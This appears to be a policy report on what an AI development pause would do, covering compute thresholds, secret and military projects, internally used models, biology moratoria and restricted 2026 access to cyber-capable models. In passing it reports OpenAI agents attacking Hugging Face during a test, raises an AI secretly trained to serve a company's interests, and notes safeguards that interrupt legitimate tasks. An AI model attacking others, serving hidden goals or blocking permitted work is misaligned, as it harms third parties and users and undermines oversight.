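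The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists similar dangers in a 2026 paper on the best time to build superintelligence. Work might continue in secret or move to "less scrupulous actors", and an exemption for national security might shift it from civilian companies to the military. Neither author estimates how likely any of this is. The danger depends largely on what such projects could build with the computing power they could get.

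### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of k each year, it falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln k years. That is about 2.1 years if k is 3, 1.3 years if k is 6, and 10 months if k is 16.

Training a model that needs 10^27 operations today costs about $1.7 billion in chip time at the prices assumed earlier. If k is 3, a developer could train an equally capable model with 10^26 operations after 2.1 years and with 10^25 after 4.2 years. The 10^25 run would cost $17 million in chip time even if chips got no cheaper. If k is 16, it would become possible after 20 months.

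Nobody knows the true rate of algorithmic progress. The older standard estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, is about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold or 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how the results are averaged. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an international halt to frontier AI. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at about 1.6-fold when training data and model size stay the same. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

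| Estimate | Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold | 4.9 years |
| Older estimate, 2012–23 | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Gundlach's figure leaves out better training data, which may account for most of the improvement. MIRI's could be too high if developers have got better at preparing models for the tests used to compare them. Epoch AI points out that a tenfold improvement each year would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs. Better data might explain some of that gain, but the comparison is still a reason to be careful with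 the high figures.

Legislators can change a threshold, but they may disagree about whether to raise or lower it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects the threshold to rise over time so that it still covers only a few frontier systems. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) wants governments to lower it whenever a dangerous model can be built with less computation. Raising the threshold spares small developers but eventually lets them build systems the law once treated as dangerous, while lowering it would in time bring universities and ordinary businesses under the law. Barnett thinks this kind of regulation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

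Training thresholds also leave out *inference*, the computation used to run a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no existing threshold regime that attaches duties to it. A developer might match a model trained with 10^26 operations by training a smaller one with 10^24 and letting it make many attempts at each problem. But if dangerous results took a lot of computing each time, only large data centres could produce them, and a government enforcing a pause would already be watching those.

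### Catching up is easier than leading

These rates mostly describe how quickly others can match what a leading company has already done. One way to match it is distillation. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the original model's abilities for about 3% of the computation. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it can't take a developer much beyond the frontier.

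To advance the frontier, researchers have to test new methods, often on large models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) therefore suggests that limiting computing could slow the discovery of more efficient methods. The best methods may also help small projects less than large ones. In experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a modern model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in tiny training runs, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. The paper extrapolates a very long way from these runs to frontier models, so the exact gain at that scale is uncertain.

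Without a pause, a developer that never trains with more than 10^25 operations would probably stay behind leaders that use 10^27, because the leaders also benefit from better methods and can buy more chips. If the leaders' training runs kept growing about fourfold a year, as notable models' runs have in the past, the gap in computation would grow from 100-fold to 400-fold in a year. If a pause stopped the leaders from advancing, the small developer could legally catch up in 4.2 years if better methods made training three times as efficient each year, or in 20 months if they made it 16 times as efficient.

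A short pause therefore gives small developers little chance to take over the frontier, but a long one could let them do so if the threshold stays fixed and methods keep improving. A pause might also attract money to them. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a contributor to the group Anima Labs says few people now fund small-scale research on new methods because they expect the frontier companies to find them first. If those companies had to stop, such research would become a better investment. The same person doubts that limits on training could go unbroken for more than three or four years, but gives no calculation.

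A developer below the threshold would be exempt from the audits, published safety plans and incident reports that the law requires of large companies. Courts, customers and journalists could still hold it to account. It would also be easier to bring back under the rules than a hidden project, because legislators would know about it.

### Models that nobody can recall

Training a model costs the same whether or not its weights are published, which is why the strongest open-weight models come from well-funded companies, most of them Chinese. If a pause bound those companies too, open models would stop improving along with closed ones, except for what developers could do below the pause's threshold.

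Models already published would remain available. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A group that could never afford a $170 million training run might therefore adapt the resulting model for less than $2 million. The group would start close to the old frontier, though fine-tuning alone is unlikely to take it far beyond.

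The last open-weight models published before a pause would determine how much companies and researchers without access to newer closed models could do during it. They would also have more reason to improve the open models.

When Anthropic finds that people are misusing Claude, it can close their accounts or change the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch, and nobody can supervise every copy or report every accident.

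### Could a secret project reach the frontier?

A secret project would need many chips (320,000 for the three-month run in the earlier example), a lot of electricity, and specialists, and people might notice that those specialists had left other work. About 99% of the computing relevant to AI is in large data centres that their owners could declare, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Barnett adds that few researchers can advance the frontier, so even a government might struggle to recruit them unnoticed.

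Authorities would probably need several sources of information to find secret projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure channels for whistleblowers as well as ordinary intelligence work. But *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that smaller hidden facilities are harder to detect, and that inspectors could not rule out some fairly large ones. Better training methods make this problem worse because they let smaller facilities do more.

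Plan A, a detailed proposal from the AI Futures Project, calls for the United States and China to slow down together. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, gives a colleague's median estimate that a well-run secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI computing under the plan. The team thinks an American project could probably divert a similar amount, but has studied that case less closely. The co-author sees about a 20% chance that, in the first ten years, a secret project overtakes the agreement or is on course to do so. Another colleague sees about a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or significantly weakens in that time. These figures are judgments, and *Additional research for Plan A* says team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain.

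Suppose the largest project before a pause used 10% of the world's AI computing power, and a secret project had 0.5%, or a twentieth as much. If the legal frontier stood still and methods became three times as efficient each year, the secret project could match it in about 2.7 years. If they became ten times as efficient each year, it would need about 16 months. Catching up would take longer under a slowdown than under a complete stop, because the legal projects would still be advancing.

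A longer pause also makes a breach more dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind a leader. Because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, it would take 12 months to catch up if only the leader stopped. But if both pause for two years while their stocks of chips grow, a follower that then breaks the agreement could catch up in under six months. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months, so slower growth in chips would leave more time to respond.

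Even so, a few slow secret projects could be less dangerous than several fast public ones. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing, so a project with a twentieth of the leader's computing moves at about 22% of the leader's speed when their models are equally good. If danger grew in proportion to progress, replacing the leader with that secret project would make things worse only if the secret work were more than about 4.5 times as dangerous per step. Secret researchers might well be that careless, and several secret projects would add to the danger. Belrose predicts that illegal laboratories would care less about safety, but for this to make a pause backfire, they would also have to make enough progress for their carelessness to outweigh the slowdown elsewhere.

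### Exemptions for national security

A government project with a legal exemption wouldn't have to hide from its own country's inspectors, so it could be much larger than an illegal one. It might still take time to build. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for stronger security, says such a project would need a new data centre designed to keep spies out, and that essential infrastructure takes years. A government in a hurry could hire OpenAI or Anthropic and use existing data centres, in which case the same people might continue the same research for a military customer.

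If work moved to a secret project, much of it would be hidden from outsiders. Journalists and independent testers would probably have no access, and people harmed by a system might struggle to get evidence for a lawsuit. Bostrom expects more attention to destructive uses, a greater risk that someone could use AI to seize power, and perhaps less competent work on alignment. Legislative committees could still supervise the project in secret, but their members would need technical advisers who were allowed to see it.

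Bostrom considers some kinds of pause more likely than others to move work to the military. A leading company that uses its own lead to work on safety creates few reasons for such a move. A national moratorium creates more, especially if it exempts defence. An international ban might avoid the problem if it covered all new frontier systems and inspectors could enforce it. Otherwise, development might continue only in secret programmes and in the least cooperative countries.

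Supporters of a pause can fairly answer that these problems describe a failed pause and don't make unrestricted development safer. But a legislator has to judge the pause that would actually pass. Keeping any exemption narrow would help. For example, defence agencies could be allowed to use existing models but held to the same training limits as companies, and inspectors with security clearance could check that they comply. It would be harder to convince foreign governments of this, since few countries would let a rival's inspectors into a military data centre.

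### Systems that stay inside the company

If a law restricts only the release of a model, its developer can still use the model for research. Suppose the model makes that research one and a half times as fast. During a six-month ban on release, the developer would make nine months of progress at its usual pace, while a rival without such a model would make six. The rival also couldn't study the new model or learn from its answers. A rule meant to restrain the leading developer could therefore increase its lead, while the public thought that frontier development had stopped.

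Internal systems can also do harm directly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, and a ban on release would not have prevented the attack. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by someone who works at METR, raises the possibility that a company could train an AI system to secretly serve the company's interests, even after governments and armies had come to depend on it. The author would like companies to publish how they train their systems, but expects outside audits to be the realistic substitute.

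Governments could start by requiring companies to report what their unreleased systems can do. Barnett recommends mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and protection for employees who speak up. A stricter version would station inspectors permanently at the companies, as the United States does at nuclear power plants. California already has a modest reporting duty under SB 53, which requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

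Such reports make it harder for a company to advance in secret, but they don't slow it down, and a summary may arrive after the company has used the model to help build its successor. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, which would restrict internal use directly. In the example above, a 90-day wait would set the leader back about a month and a half of ordinary progress for each new model. A follower whose models speed up its research less would lose less time, and a legally exempt government project would lose none.

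## What did moratoria in other fields do to who did the work?

We have little direct evidence from AI about where restricted work would go, but we have more from biology. Biologists and their governments have halted research several times since 1974, and in four of those cases we can tell, at least roughly, who stopped and who carried on.

| Case | What it restricted | Whom it bound | Who stopped | Who continued | What came next |
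|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Two types of experiment | Nobody legally; the request went to scientists worldwide | Everyone, as far as anyone knows | Scientists doing other gene splicing | Safety rules for holders of federal grants |
| Human embryonic stem cells, 2001–09 | US federal money for work on newer cells | Scientists using federal grants | Many American laboratories, for a few years | Laboratories with private, state or foreign money | Federal money for newer cells |
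| Dangerous virus experiments, 2014–17 | New US federal money | Laboratories with US grants, at home and abroad | 21 projects at first, 11 in the end | Exempted projects; anyone with other money | Case-by-case review, then a new halt in 2025 |
| Gene-edited babies, no end date | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Scientists and doctors, by law or professional norm | Nearly everyone | He Jiankui, in China | Tougher Chinese law; start-ups that want to try again |

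### Gene splicing, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making recombinant DNA, and copy it inside bacteria. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Berg and colleagues asked only for care with other animal DNA, and admitted that the danger was a matter of judgment and that hardly any data existed.

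Many scientists protested the recombinant DNA moratorium, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Cook-Deegan also knew of no violation when writing *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a review for a US bioethics commission. The moratorium lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that the research could resume under strict safety rules.

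The halt doesn't seem to have changed who led the field. The letter's eleven signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique, and nobody used the seven months to overtake them. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, in 1976.

The rules that followed affected the competition more. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, made them a condition of its grants. Congress never extended them to private industry, though many companies complied voluntarily.

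In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a carrier (a small ring of bacterial DNA) that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. According to Cook-Deegan, he had misunderstood the rules. He destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier that was technically worse and less safe. The university still announced its success in May, but twenty years later the episode was part of a court fight over the patent.

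Human insulin was a more valuable goal, and the rules for human genes were stricter. Walter Gilbert's Harvard team had to take its experiment to a high-security British military laboratory in September 1978, where the experiment failed. Genentech and its partners had already built the human gene chemically, a method that the strictest rules did not cover. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that critics suspected a group with a contract from the drug company Eli Lilly of taking shortcuts. Lilly's human insulin became the first commercial health product made with recombinant DNA technology. Johnson, in *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology*, notes that work on it began before there were federal guidelines for large-scale production. The rules slowed the university teams more than Genentech, but they weren't the only reason Genentech won. The insulin gene is also short, which made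 it fairly easy to build.

In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, went abroad and put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. Federal rules on human subjects still applied to him through his university, and he lost several grants and resigned as head of his department.

American politicians once worried about Japan much as they now worry about China. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015), they feared Japan might seize the new biotech industry if the United States "dropped the ball". American companies still went on to lead the industry.

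### Stem cells, 2001–09

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them from a human embryo destroys the embryo. James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, partly with money from the company Geron. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal grants could pay for research only on existing cell lines (stocks of cells that keep renewing themselves). Scientists could still use private or state money for any embryonic stem cell research.

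The policy also opened the first clear route to federal money for this research, so it was restrictive only compared with what scientists had hoped for and what some foreign governments allowed.

In *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research* (2006), Owen-Smith and McCormick found a distinct gap opening between American and foreign publications and warned that it would probably grow. A simple count of publications can't show whether the policy caused the gap, because other countries were catching up in many sciences.

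To deal with this, *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared stem cell research with research on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. That field emerged at about the same time and had no special funding limits. The study took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, and counted the later papers that cited each one, with separate counts for lead authors in the United States and elsewhere. Its estimate of the policy's effect is any extra shortfall in American follow-up work on stem cells, compared with RNA interference.

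American follow-up work on the stem cell papers was 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002–03 and 29% below in 2004–07. By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically clear. The result was similar in a comparison with other papers from the same journals. It was weaker in a comparison with papers on other kinds of stem cell, where only 2002–03 showed a clear drop, but that comparison is less reliable because researchers could easily switch between the two fields.

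The 2001 figure is odd, because most papers published that year came from work that began before Bush's announcement. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty around the 2000 election discouraged scientists, which would mean some of them held back before there was any rule.

Rich universities coped best. Output fell by about 33% on average at the 25 leading American universities and by 46% at other institutions, and the leading group recovered almost completely. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Scientists who took both federal and private money had to keep the work funded by each physically separate, which could require a second laboratory with its own staff and equipment. According to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in California said he was limiting his work in the field because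 of these burdens.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) concluded more optimistically, in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research on these cells. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010, and American scientists had contributed to 34% of them. The American share in the same years was 29% for other stem cell research and 34% for RNA interference.

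The two studies can be reconciled. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers in the field's first five years, so even a severe early shortage would barely affect the total of 1,847. Furman and colleagues measured that early period separately. American research probably fell behind for about three years and then recovered most of the loss.

State money came too late to start the recovery. American work began to recover in 2004, but no state paid out grants until New Jersey did in December 2005. Private donors and foreign partners better explain those early years. From about 2007, publications rose in the states that had funded the research early and fell in those that never funded it. California ended up with 30% of American publications and Massachusetts with 12%.

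Some of the work also moved abroad, or at least was shared with scientists there. Almost 30% of American papers had foreign co-authors. American scientists chose partners in countries with permissive rules 3.9 times as often as partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times as often in other fields used for comparison. Researchers in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that America's reluctance gave them a real chance in the field. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argued that the policy had increased stem cell funding worldwide by bringing in states, companies and charities.

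President Obama lifted the limits in March 2009, but American output did not surge. DeRouen, McCormick and colleagues (2012) found in *The Race Is On* that growth in American publications slowed and that the number then fell in 2010. By another count, the American share hardly changed between 2007 and 2011. Two years is a short time to see an effect, and by then scientists could use a newer method to make similar cells without embryos.

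### Cutting off money and banning the work

Some countries outlawed research on human embryonic stem cells instead of only withholding money. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries as "constrained", typically because they had such a ban. Scientists in those ten contributed to 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells, less than half their share in other stem cell research (28%) or RNA interference (25%). The American share was about normal by the same comparison.

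Classifying countries this way takes some judgment. Japan is on the constrained list, but Furman and colleagues describe its policy as permissive. Without Japan, the constrained countries' shares are about 7%, 19% and 15%, so the pattern holds. *Policies stymie stem cell progress* (Gawrylewski) reports that Levine (2008) compared 16 countries, also using RNA interference papers, and found that those with fewer restrictions did better. These comparisons don't prove that the laws caused the whole difference. A country where most people object to embryo research may have both a strict law and few scientists who want to do it.

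A ban on public money can also reduce oversight. For most of the period from 1974 to 1997, the US government refused to pay for research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Private clinics did the research instead, paying for it with patients' fees and donations. A congressional agency said in 1988 that the policy had removed "the most direct line of authority" the government had over the field. Cook-Deegan adds that the government could no longer monitor the work.

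This is the best historical support for the fear that restrictions move work to less accountable actors. But in the stem cell case, much of the work went to Harvard and state-funded laboratories in California, which operated in public view.

Withdrawing public grants would achieve little in frontier AI because companies pay for their own training runs. A national moratorium would be closer to the constrained countries' laws than to Bush's policy.

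### Dangerous viruses, 2014–17

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, showed they could make bird flu spread between ferrets through the air. Scientists call this gain-of-function research because it gives a virus new abilities. About 40 flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. They then said work could resume in countries that had settled their safety rules. Researchers with American funding had to wait longer, wherever they worked.

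In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked other scientists to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS.

The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review. The first two projects to pass belonged to Fouchier and Kawaoka, the scientists whose work had started the argument. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research.

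The American grant that supported coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology began in June 2014, four months before the pause that critics sometimes say pushed such risky work to China. In 2016 NIH decided that the grant's planned experiments fell outside the pause. That is evidence that a narrow definition let work continue, but not that the pause moved it. Nobody seems to have compared American and foreign publications for this pause, as Furman and colleagues did for stem cells, and with only 21 projects it would be hard to separate a real effect from chance.

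### Gene-edited babies

A change to an embryo's genes can pass to all its descendants. Rules against making such changes in humans existed before the CRISPR editing tool made them practical. By 1997, Germany had made it a crime, Britain was refusing to license it, and the American committee that reviewed gene therapy would not "at present" consider proposals. Since late 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from reviewing applications for trials with edited embryos, which blocks privately funded trials too.

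In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited in an attempt to protect them from HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. Official Chinese guidance had forbidden such pregnancies since 2003, but the penalties were unclear. Several American scientists had known or suspected what he was planning, but none publicly warned about it.

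The first breach, by He Jiankui, did not start a rush to copy it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019 and fined him 3 million yuan. The case also led China to make implanting edited embryos a specific crime from March 2021. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to do something similar, but he did not go ahead after the Russian health ministry called it premature.

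He Jiankui's project isn't a clear case of displacement either. He had studied in the United States, but he moved back to China years before the project, and not to escape American rules. A better example is a related technique that replaces faulty mitochondria, small cell structures with their own genes. In 2016 a New York fertility doctor announced that he had used it in Mexico, where he said there were no rules. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up with $30 million to research embryo editing, had looked at the United Arab Emirates as a possible location. If investors keep funding this work, they will test the norm more than He Jiankui did.

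### How far the comparison reaches

The ratings in this table are rough judgments about the features most likely to affect whether restricted work moves.

| Feature | Gene splicing, 1974 | Stem cells, 2001 | Virus experiments, 2014 | Edited babies, 2018 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | A university laboratory | A laboratory, sometimes two | A high-security laboratory | A fertility clinic and cheap editing tools | Up to $1.7 billion in chip time for one run |
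| Visibility | High, once published | High, once published | Grants visible; daily work less so | Low until birth | Data centres visible; what runs in them is not |
| Commercial reward | Distant | Distant | Very small | Possibly large, later | Tens of billions of dollars a year |
| Capable groups | Few | Very few at first | Few | Many | A handful |
| Shared norms | Strong | Divided over embryos | Divided over the risk | Strong | Divided over the risk |

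Frontier AI resembles gene splicing in 1974 mainly in that few groups can do the work. A short joint pause could therefore leave the order of competitors unchanged, as the 1974 pause did. But in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg doubted that the method would work again, because newer disputes often involve economic self-interest as well as conflicts over values. In 1974 no company was selling a product of gene splicing, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would be pausing the work that most of their expected income depends on.

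Violations are also easier to detect in science because scientists gain little from a discovery until they publish it. Even He Jiankui announced his gene-edited babies. An AI company can profit from a secret model by using it for its own research, so an absence of known violations would be weaker evidence of compliance in AI than it was in biology.

A small group acting alone is less likely to break a moratorium on frontier AI than one on embryo editing, because frontier models are expensive to develop. He Jiankui needed only a small team and a fertility clinic to edit embryos. But high costs don't prevent people from fine-tuning open-weight models.

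American stem cell research eventually recovered from a three-year slump, but a country narrowly ahead in AI would probably lose its lead during one that long. Suppose an American rule slowed frontier progress by 59%, the drop that Furman and colleagues estimate for 2002–03, while a foreign rival kept moving at the leader's old speed. A six-month lead would disappear in about ten months. This is only an illustration, because papers are a poor measure of speed.

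The advantage that rich universities had over others probably carries over to AI. Any restriction that is expensive to get around favours those who can pay, as Europe's privacy law for a while favoured the largest suppliers of website services. In AI, getting around a restriction might mean opening a second laboratory abroad or hiring a team of lawyers who know what the restriction's definition doesn't cover.

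None of the four cases involved a state that thought its military power depended on the restricted work. States did think this about nuclear weapons, so the nuclear case is a better guide to how governments might behave, though not to how companies might.

Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and these four are unlikely to be typical. Asilomar became famous because scientists complied and the feared accidents never happened. Berg writes that hundreds of millions of experiments have since caused no documented harm to public health. If the danger had been real, the rules might have had to stay strict as profits grew, giving more people a reason to break them. Violations are also easy to miss. A researcher who quietly ran a forbidden experiment in 1974 and got nothing worth publishing would not appear in any history of the moratorium.

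## Which uses and users would lose access?

The moratoria in biology stopped experiments, and hardly any patients lost an existing treatment. Most proposals to pause AI would also leave existing products such as ChatGPT available. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue, the supporter of a pause says it would slow the training of new systems, while inference "could keep going ahead as planned".

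Existing products might even improve. A company that spends half its computing on new models and half on customers could in principle serve twice as many customers once training stopped, or let its models work longer on each answer. Its engineers could connect the models to more software and make them cheaper to run. Uses that today's models are good enough for, such as drafting documents, customer service, and coding that a person checks, would probably grow. Uses that need a more capable or reliable model, such as running a research project for weeks without supervision, would have to wait. Existing models would also slowly go out of date. A model can search the web for news, but it would give a programmer worse help with a language invented after its training.

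How much a company could improve its products depends on whether the law counts fine-tuning as training. Irving's voluntary pause would not restrict product work. The Sanders–Casar bill limits fine-tuning, so a company would break the law if it adapted a system above the threshold to read medical records.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italians lost access to ChatGPT from 31 March 2023 until 28 April, when OpenAI met the demands of Italy's data protection authority, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024). The authority had found on 30 March that OpenAI was collecting and processing personal data in violation of privacy law. The restriction was roughly the opposite of a training pause, because users lost an existing product while OpenAI could go on training new models.

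Italian programmers seem to have coped with the block. The first version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) measured activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It found no systematic effect on total activity and concluded that Italian users soon recovered from a short disruption. The block mainly harmed people who had opened their accounts before 2016 and people with 15 followers or fewer. But Italians could get around it with a VPN, a service that hides a user's location, so the study can't show what a complete loss of access would do. Activity counts are also a poor measure of code quality.

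When Italy banned ChatGPT, small Italian investors lost a cheap way to analyse companies, while foreign investors kept access. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compared the share prices of different Italian firms during the ban, which had surprised the markets. According to Olin Business School's *A cautionary tale* (2023), the gap between what buyers offered for shares and what sellers would accept widened because some investors now knew more than others. It widened most for firms with little analyst coverage and few institutional or foreign investors.

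One month of share prices is weak evidence of what AI is worth to an economy, and these prices are from 2023, when few companies had AI agents doing long tasks for them. A sudden ban would disrupt more work now.

### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have held back several AI products from the European Union. The reasons given at the time were mostly unrelated to the EU's AI Act, though people often blame it.

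| Product | Reason given | When Europeans got it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot (2023) | Privacy law: the Irish regulator wanted more information | July 2023, about four months after the first American users |
| Meta's AI assistant (2024) | Privacy law: the Irish regulator objected to training on Europeans' posts | March 2025, about nine months after Meta shelved the launch |
| Meta's Llama models that process images (2024) | "Unpredictable" European regulation | Meta's licences for Llama 3.2's image models and Llama 4 excluded developers based in the EU |
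| Apple Intelligence on iPhones (2024) | Competition law: the Digital Markets Act | Spring 2025, about five months after the United States |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator (2024) | No particular law | February 2025, under three months after the United States |

The AI Act could hardly have directly caused these delays, because its duties for general-purpose models only began in August 2025, but companies may have held products back in anticipation of those duties. Their public explanations also deserve some suspicion. Apple was fighting the Digital Markets Act when it blamed that law for the delay, and customers' disappointment helped its case.

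Four of the five products arrived within a year, and Europeans could use rival products while they waited. Llama was a bigger loss for European start-ups that wanted to build on it. These examples suggest that ordinary regulation more often delays products by months than keeps them out permanently, but companies don't announce every product they decide not to launch.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that an American order, rather than a European law, cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, from Claude Mythos in 2026.

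### Who got the strongest models in 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos in April but did not offer it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It instead chose eleven US-based launch partners for Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that look after critical software, and later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

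In June the US government took over some decisions about who could use Anthropic's models. It issued an export-control order, and Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide, as iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reported. Some early testers, including Cisco, kept their preview version. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes these organisations as American.

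The public got Claude Fable instead. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable refuses high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences, or passes them to another Claude model.

OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. It planned to give the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). But as of November, an OpenAI help page still reserved them for organisations in the stricter Daybreak Red tier. OpenAI chooses these organisations by considering their identity, the risks, the intended use and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity generally. Buying a contract does not guarantee a place. Other customers get Astra with its standard safeguards, which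 OpenAI admits may interrupt legitimate tasks, even some that seem unrelated to security.

Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon for a much shorter time. On 30 September it gave the model to members of its Fairwind Program while taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release testing of models, according to Droid Life's *Gemini 4 Argon is Here But Not For You* (2026). The programme had more than 650 partners when Flynn (2026) announced it that month in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms get priority. Google also checks applicants' security history and ethical record and forbids them to share access, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

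Thirteen days later, Google opened Argon to developers and paying subscribers (Search Engine Journal, *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode*). In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) described it in the announcement's title as "available for everyone", but free users still had to wait. Approved defenders also get a version with specialised cyber capabilities, according to The News' *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

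Anthropic has measured how much difference approval makes. In October it merged its security programmes into one with three levels of access, and tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, five times each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports these results:

| User's level of access | Attempts that met a block | Attempts that succeeded |
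|---|---|---|
| No special approval | 50 of 50, at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access, for authorised simulated attacks | 0 | 34 |

The test used attacks, so it overstates what ordinary defenders lose. Anyone can still ask Claude to review code, fix known flaws or look for new ones in source code they own. Specialized Access, the level above these, is for testing systems such as power grids and flight software. Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together.

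### Is the head start worth it?

Flynn argues that restricted access gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have equally good tools. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. About a quarter of the total were critical or high in severity. These are Anthropic's figures, and finding a flaw doesn't fix it, but the partners clearly did useful work in that time. Simon Willison, a programmer who was not one of the partners, called the extra time "a reasonable trade-off".

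People outside the programme benefit when a partner repairs software they also use. A small hospital that runs Linux is safer once it installs a fix from the Linux Foundation, but customers of other banks gain nothing when JPMorganChase fixes its internal systems.

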